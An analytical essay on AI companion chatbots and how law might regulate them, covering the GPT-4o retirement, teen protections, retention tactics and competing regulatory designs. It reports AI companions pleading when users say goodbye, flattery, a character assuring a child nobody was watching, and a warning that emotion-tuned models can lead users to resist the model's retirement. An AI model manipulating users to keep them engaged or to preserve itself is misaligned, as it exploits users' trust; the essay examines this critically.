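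Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection." Under it, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and should offer emotional support while caring that the person has other support too. This is close to what Manzini and colleagues ask for, and it has the same problem, which is that a chatbot may shape the person's reflection as well as their reliance. Claude also sometimes broke the rules in the EUDAIMONIA tests, though the rules were the researchers', not Anthropic's.

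Developers who publish specifications for how their models should behave at least give outsiders something to test. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models against their developers' own specifications. Companion app makers seem rarely to publish anything comparable.

Character.AI took one of the strictest steps in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November, with a two-hour daily limit until then. The company gave up something teenagers wanted, so this was more than a public-relations gesture. But it had offered such chats for about three years, and it acted a year after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a Character.AI character assuring a researcher who was pretending to be 12 that nobody could see them.

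OpenAI has kept teenagers as users and added protections. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that the company launched a separate version for them in August. But protections can fail. Brinsa also describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the two failures show that parents shouldn't rely on the alerts.

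Some AI companions openly reward affection. Ani, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had an affection score that rose when users pleased the character and unlocked more intimate behavior. Lange lists such "graduated intimacy mechanics" among the features that lead people to expect a real relationship. A visible score at least lets users see that they are playing a game. But it also makes kindness a way to earn sexual content and gives users something to lose by leaving.

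### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to withdraw a product people are attached to, even one sold as a general-purpose assistant. On August 7, 2025, the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed it for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during GPT-5's launch. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers.

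Lai analyzed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% were about relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people objected most to having no choice. Wu collected 61,846 posts through March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 42% were requests for access to GPT-4o, and 46% were calls for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. People who post under a protest hashtag aren't typical users, and the posts Lai analyzed came from only 381 accounts. Still, much of what these users asked for was fair treatment, which a company can provide even when it can't keep a model forever.

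Wu also recounts that from September 2025, while the model was still on offer, ChatGPT could switch users to another one during emotional conversations, whichever model they had chosen. That may be good crisis care, but it replaces a familiar voice when someone is most upset, so ChatGPT should at least notify the user of the switch.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the 0.1% figure understates its popularity among those who could. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to give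 "plenty of notice."

OpenAI had good reasons to retire GPT-4o. It had to roll back the model's flattery in April 2025, and Small notes that several wrongful-death lawsuits mention the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On that view, the protests are partly an effect of that tuning. A company that believes a model is hurting people should retire it even if others love it.

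But the reasons OpenAI announced were low use and better replacements, not danger. If danger was the reason, users deserved to hear it. If it wasn't, the company could probably have given such a small group more than fifteen days' notice. It could have closed the model to new users first, set an end date months ahead, and let people try the replacement alongside the old model. A therapist closing a practice would normally do something similar for patients.

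OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o users had shaped GPT-5.1, one of the replacements, but it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 in February lost a second model within a month.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to rebuild GPT-4o for themselves. OpenAI still offered the model to software developers, but Wu points out that the most recent fixed version dated from November 2024, so it lacked later changes. Some protesters wanted OpenAI to release the model for anyone to run, which would have ended the company's power to take it away, but also its power to fix or monitor it.

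### Who is responsible?

Several people may have contributed to a companion character's line "You're leaving already?" They could include a model maker who trained the model to be agreeable, an app maker who wrote the character as a lonely captain, a manager who set a target for return visits, and a designer who ran the test that picked the line.

The app maker bears most of the responsibility, because it chose the character, saw the test results and earned the money. Anthropic similarly holds that companies building on Claude take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms when they accept its usage policies. That is reasonable for prices and notifications, which the model maker may never see, but less reasonable for behavior that comes from the model's training. A model maker can test how its model behaves when told to play a lonely companion, and it can refuse to serve apps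 that exploit their users. OpenAI makes both the model and the app for ChatGPT, so it can't pass the responsibility to another company.

An app company's manager usually bears more responsibility than its designer. A designer who must raise the share of users who return the next day from 31% to 33% by Friday has few honest ways to do it. She can still object in writing, propose a different measure or refuse to build the worst version, and under the ACM's code, members should report risks they notice. Her share of the responsibility doesn't excuse the company. Lange makes the same point about financial firms, which have their own obligations regardless of what their individual advisers owe.

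### Why competition may defeat restraint

Suppose two companion apps start the year with 100,000 subscribers each. One has its companions act sad when users say goodbye, and it keeps 97% of its subscribers each month. The other lets users leave without this and keeps 95%. After twelve months, the first has about 69,000 left and the second about 54,000. The first can spend the extra income on advertising and better models, and investors will notice.

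Customers may punish a company whose chatbot gets clingy when they say goodbye, but the farewell experiments suggest that they would tolerate a "one more thing" hook. They may even reward flattery, as participants did in the sycophancy experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Avoiding these tactics is easier for a company that sells mainly to businesses, or has cash to spare, than for one like Character.AI's maker, whose computing bill was nearly twice its best month's revenue.

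Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for legal duties instead of voluntary commitments. Ambrose prefers industry standards, parental controls and narrow safeguards, partly because broad rules could cut children off from useful tools. An industry standard can work without a statute if someone with leverage enforces it. For example, Apple and Google could refuse to list companion apps that ignore users' goodbyes, which would hold every companion app in their stores to the same rule.

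## Should personalization and companionship have a category of their own?

The best-known argument against writing separate law for a new technology is Easterbrook's *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Courts decide many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. Easterbrook, a US federal judge, argued that people should study contracts and torts to understand these cases, because a course on horses would miss the principles that connect these cases to the rest of the law. He thought the same of the internet. He expected what he knew about it to be out of date within five years, and he advised lawmakers who don't know what is best to let people make their own arrangements.

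Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the argument to AI. He thinks fraud law, the FTC Act and state consumer statutes already cover dark patterns, because these rules apply to a seller's conduct toward customers in any medium. A fake countdown timer, for example, is a lie about a deadline that a shopkeeper could also tell aloud. Dickinson would leave milder tricks to customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

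In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied to Easterbrook that general rules often depend on unstated facts. A ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop because the clerk can see that a customer is a child. Online, sellers couldn't tell which customers were children, so the same ban stopped working. Lawmakers could change the rule or push programmers to make age detectable again, for instance with a browser that signals that its user is a minor. Ambrose's proposal to mark a child's device is much the same idea.

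Together, the two arguments suggest that general rules fail for AI companions if they assume something about buyers and sellers that these products make untrue, and if courts and lawmakers haven't already found a way to do without that assumption in other areas. Even then, the remedy might be a better general rule. In 1931 the US Supreme Court stopped the FTC from acting against the seller of an obesity cure because the agency hadn't shown harm to competitors. Congress responded in 1938 by banning deceptive practices in general, rather than passing a law specific to obesity cures.

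Consumer law relies on at least four assumptions: buyers know what they want before a seller tries to influence them, harm happens in an identifiable transaction, buyers keep their distance from sellers, and a sales practice affects most customers in roughly the same way. People who want a separate category argue, in effect, that AI companions undermine all four.

### Products that change what people want

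An AI companion can change the preferences its user judges it by, but so can a casino. Someone who sits down planning to spend £20 may, by midnight, want only to win back the £500 they have lost.

General law dealt badly with gamblers who tried to bar themselves from betting. Graham Calvert, an English greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill to bar him, but it failed to do so and he lost about £2 million. In 2008 the courts accepted that the company had broken a duty to him but awarded him nothing, because he would probably have ruined himself with another bookmaker. Britain's gambling regulator now requires online operators to join GAMSTOP, a scheme that lets people bar themselves from all of these operators at once.

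Self-exclusion suits companions because people choose it while they are away from the product. In the afternoon, when he isn't tempted, the man could bar himself from talking to the ship's captain after 11 p.m. Unlike a slot machine, the captain can ask him why he wants to leave, so he would need a way to set the limit without going through her.

This comparison gives some support to special rules, since negligence law didn't protect Calvert and a gambling scheme now offers that protection. But it doesn't show that a similar scheme must be limited to companions, since people might want the same right for games, shopping apps and video feeds.

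### Harm without a transaction

In *AI Companions and Family Law*, the law professor Clare Huntington makes one of the fullest cases for treating companions as different. She argues that people use other kinds of AI to get something done but are in a relationship with a companion, so rules designed for consumer products don't account for the human drive to form attachments and the vulnerability that comes with it. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) similarly argues that dependence and isolation tend to build up over many exchanges and rarely come from one bad message.

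Lawmakers have dealt with gradual harm before. Since 2015, prosecutors in England and Wales have been able to charge someone with controlling or coercing a partner or relative through repeated behavior, even if no single act would be a crime. In the United States, according to Huntington, only a minority of states explicitly regulate emotional abuse between partners. Such abuse is hard to define and often happens in private, without any record. She expects proof to be less of a problem with AI companions, because companies seem to record what their chatbots write.

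Dozens of US states made a related complaint about social media in October 2023, when they sued Meta over features that they said kept teenagers scrolling and damaged their mental health. The states relied heavily on general consumer law, and the harm they alleged came from years of use, so a general statute can at least get such a claim before a judge.

Abuse law fits a companion that belittles its user and turns him against his friends, but it fits the captain less well if she is simply charming every night until her user stops seeing anyone else. Family law can't help much in that case either because, as Huntington acknowledges, it doesn't cover friendship.

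General rules come closest to failing when a man enjoys talking to an AI companion so much that he stops visiting his brother. That may be only because nobody has shown that charm is a wrong. A neighbor whose company had the same effect wouldn't owe anyone damages. But unlike the neighbor, the companion's developer may earn more when the man stays longer, and may have tested which remarks keep people talking.

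### Trust and confidences

People also formed attachments to broadcast voices long before AI companions existed. In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called one-sided relationships with performers "parasocial." One of their examples was the Lonesome Gal, a radio character who spoke to each listener as if he were her sweetheart and who received thousands of marriage proposals. No legislature seems to have thought a law was needed for her, but she couldn't hear her listeners' replies, whereas an AI companion takes in what users confide and can use it.

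Romance fraudsters do that too, and ordinary fraud law covers them because the victim believes the invented person is real. Fraser and colleagues cite catfishing, in which someone uses an invented identity online, as evidence that people can become deeply involved with a partner who doesn't exist as they imagine. The man with the captain has a similar attachment but no false belief, so he has no obvious fraud claim.

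English judges developed a more promising tool, the doctrine of undue influence, in the nineteenth century. Under it, a trusted person who receives a gift that ordinary motives don't explain may have to show that the giver acted freely. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood and given her fortune to its head tried to get some of it back after leaving. The Court of Appeal accepted that the head's influence over her made the gifts suspect, even without proof of a lie or threat. The woman still lost because she had waited too long.

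Figueroa mentions a married man who spent $10,000 on extras in a virtual-girlfriend app. A court could ask the app's maker to show that he spent the money freely, but only if it first treated his trust in the character as trust in the company. The doctrine also undoes only gifts and bargains, so it would not address the time users lose to the app.

Therapy is a closer match because confiding in the therapist is part of the service. In Columbia Law School's interview *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, Huntington notes that the state licenses therapists before any harm occurs because the relationship is unequal. She wants similar gatekeeping for mental health apps that use companions. That seems right for an app that offers to treat depression, since an examiner can check whether the treatment is sound. Such gatekeeping would be strange for the captain, because no body of knowledge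 qualifies someone to be a friend.

### The same feature helps one user and harms another

A goodnight message from an AI companion may comfort one user and keep another awake. Alcohol and gambling also affect people differently, and governments usually respond with crude limits that protect some customers and merely annoy others. In Britain, for example, adults under 25 may stake no more than £2 a spin on online slot machines, while older adults may stake £5.

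*From bans to recalls* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, takes medicine as a model. Companies must prove that drugs and medical devices are safe before selling them, but regulators have never required this of information technology. The paper proposes treating strict laws on AI companions as recalls, like those for cars and medicines, so that companies can build safer products without losing out to less careful rivals. However, regulators accept some harm from medicines partly because a doctor decides who should take them, and people use AI companions without a prescription.

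The maker of an AI companion may still know a good deal about which users are at risk, and negligence law already takes that kind of knowledge into account. In 1950 Britain's House of Lords ruled in favor of a garage worker who was blind in one eye and lost the sight of the other at work. His employer knew about the blind eye and should have given him goggles, even if it didn't owe them to workers with two good eyes. A company whose notes show that a user has hardly slept since his divorce is in a similar position, although lost sleep is much harder to sue over than a lost eye.

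So none of the four differences is new, and other fields of law have tools that consumer law lacks. This counts against the claim that companions involve a new kind of wrong, but it doesn't show that existing law is enough, because those other fields mostly don't cover chatbots. A companion also combines features that used to come separately. It knows about the man's divorce, as a therapist might, but it can also be designed to keep him using it, as a slot machine is, with retention tests run on millions of users.

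### Freedom, stigma and panic

Governments mostly let adults choose bad partners, join strict religious orders and spend whole winters playing chess. A man who prefers an AI companion to his neighbors could ask for the same treatment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises the question of whether parents or governments should decide even for children, since families differ in their values and in the risks they accept. Huntington partly agrees about adults, for whom she suggests lighter measures such as warning labels. She accepts that an adult might choose a "possessive boyfriend" character that regulators could keep from minors.

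A rule about the company's conduct needn't take that choice away. It could require the captain to accept the man's first goodbye unless he has asked her to be clingy. He would keep her company and lose only a tactic he never requested. The liberty objection is stronger against vague duties. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, objects to a North Carolina bill that would impose a "duty of loyalty" on chatbot companies. If companies can't tell what loyalty requires, they may restrict companions for everyone to avoid being sued.

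A separate category could also stigmatize people who benefit from companions. Fraser and colleagues warn against treating users as ill or socially inadequate. They cite research in which loneliness was neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and note that companions often supplement human relationships. The State News (2026) reports that the researchers Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius caution against a popular proposal to constantly remind users that their companion isn't human. Such reminders may not help someone who feels alone. Rules aimed at companies avoid much of this problem, just as requiring banks to disclose their fees doesn't stigmatize their customers.

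Dickinson objects on historical grounds that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws they regret. His examples include the printing press, elevators and comic books. The comic-book scare is a good warning. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham convinced many Americans that comics caused delinquency, and publishers adopted a strict code. In 2012 the researcher Carol Tilley showed that Wertham had manipulated his evidence.

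Some of the evidence about chatbots, such as the randomized farewell experiments, is much better than that. The evidence of lasting harm is weaker, so the warning about panic is a stronger argument against broad bans than against narrow rules on conduct. Even Ambrose, who warns of moral panic and rejects talk of "addiction", thinks recent suicides and shootings involving young people show a clear need for effective rules.

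Dickinson also doubts that lawmakers can know enough to regulate AI well, given that experts still disagree about moderate drinking after a century of interest. But governments can ban alcohol sales to children without settling that question. He is more persuasive about who writes special laws. Nearly every US state has a statute on horse riding and similar activities, and these laws mostly protect stables from lawsuits by injured riders. Reports that technology companies have helped draft chatbot bills with convenient exemptions suggest that a law on AI companions could also end up protecting the industry.

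### Where an assistant becomes a companion

A woman may use the same general-purpose assistant to fix a spreadsheet and to ask whether her husband still loves her. This mixed use makes it difficult to treat companionship as a separate category. Balkin, who proposed the idea of information fiduciaries, anticipated the difficulty in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He wrote that people treat the same robot or AI agent as a person for some purposes and as an object for others, and that their attitude is unstable. He therefore advised lawyers not to look for a technology's essential characteristics apart from how people use it.

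ITIF (2026), which published Ambrose's report, wants legal definitions that separate general-purpose chatbots from AI companions, so that homework tools aren't subject to rules meant for virtual girlfriends. Fraser and colleagues want the rules to cover products like ChatGPT, because many of the most serious reported cases involved them. Both concerns are reasonable, but a definition that classifies whole products can't satisfy both, because people use the same app to get help with a spreadsheet and to talk about their marriage.

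### One problem or two?

Personalization and companionship mostly need separate answers. Rules for personalization would govern information, such as what a company may infer about someone, how long it may keep that information and whether it may use it to sell. Rules for companionship would govern conduct, such as what a character may claim to feel, how it may respond when a user says goodbye and how much notice users get before the character changes.

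A single category of "personalized companions" would miss products that offer only personalization or only companionship. If lawmakers widened it to include those products, they might burden a chatbot that remembers a user is vegetarian.

The two problems overlap when a company tries to sell to someone, or keep him from leaving, by using what he told a simulated friend. The captain does this when she brings up the man's divorce as he says goodnight. A short rule forbidding companies to use confidences for sales or retention could cover such cases. It would be a narrow version of the loyalty Balkin would require.

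### Three ways to write the rules

Lawmakers could regulate AI companions as a type of product, forbid certain practices in any product, or rely on general law and add duties for intimate conversations. Four cases show how the results might differ.

| Case | Category by product | Rules by practice | General law with added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain pleads with a man who wants to sleep | Covers it | Covers it if the list includes pleading after a goodbye | Probably covers it |
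| A general-purpose assistant slowly becomes a woman's only confidant, without any pleading | Misses it if the definition leaves out assistants | Misses it | May cover it if the company saw warning signs and ignored them |
| An insurance company's chatbot exploits a customer's fear of cancer | Misses it | Covers it | Probably covers it |
| An adult asks for a jealous companion | May forbid it | Can allow it by letting adults opt in | Probably allows it |

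A product category is the easiest option to enforce before anyone gets hurt. A regulator can keep a register, demand tests and order a recall, as Brookings proposes. But a category has the weakness Dickinson finds in special statutes generally, because it regulates one technology and leaves nearly identical conduct alone. The insurance company could use a person's fear in ways forbidden to a companion's maker. A category makes the most sense where someone has to check a product before it goes on sale, as with an app that promises therapy.

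Rules that target a practice apply to any product that uses it, and they tell companies what to avoid. Sciences Po and BEUC take this approach when they ask the EU to ban addictive features and exploitative personalization. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* proposes a similar rule for a design feature, requiring that chatbots by default not present themselves to minors as persons.

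But the lists can miss things. Australia's online safety code, which Fraser and colleagues analyze, carries penalties of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars and applies to many services that can produce or give access to harmful content, including general-purpose assistants and the platforms that distribute AI models. Yet it contains few explicit measures on unhealthy relationships with chatbots. A ban on pleading would have a similar gap if companies switched to a subtler tactic that the ban didn't list.

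Additional duties could fill such gaps. Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) describes a narrower proposal by the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, under which judges would apply product liability law so that users could sue over defective design or failure to warn. Neither proposal depends on a list of tricks, so a court could consider a whole year of conversations.

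That flexibility has drawbacks. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that companies will press for exact requirements, and that this pressure turned Britain's planned duty of care for online platforms into fairly specific rules. Courts also tend to act only after someone has suffered enough to sue. And a duty that applies only to intimate conversations gives companies a reason either to monitor everything their users write or to avoid learning which conversations are intimate.

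The woman whose assistant has become her only confidant remains the hardest case. Of the three designs, only a duty of care is likely to cover it, but someone would have to decide what the company should have done. Suggesting other people she could talk to, once the signs were clear, seems a reasonable minimum, but cutting her off would probably be worse than doing nothing.
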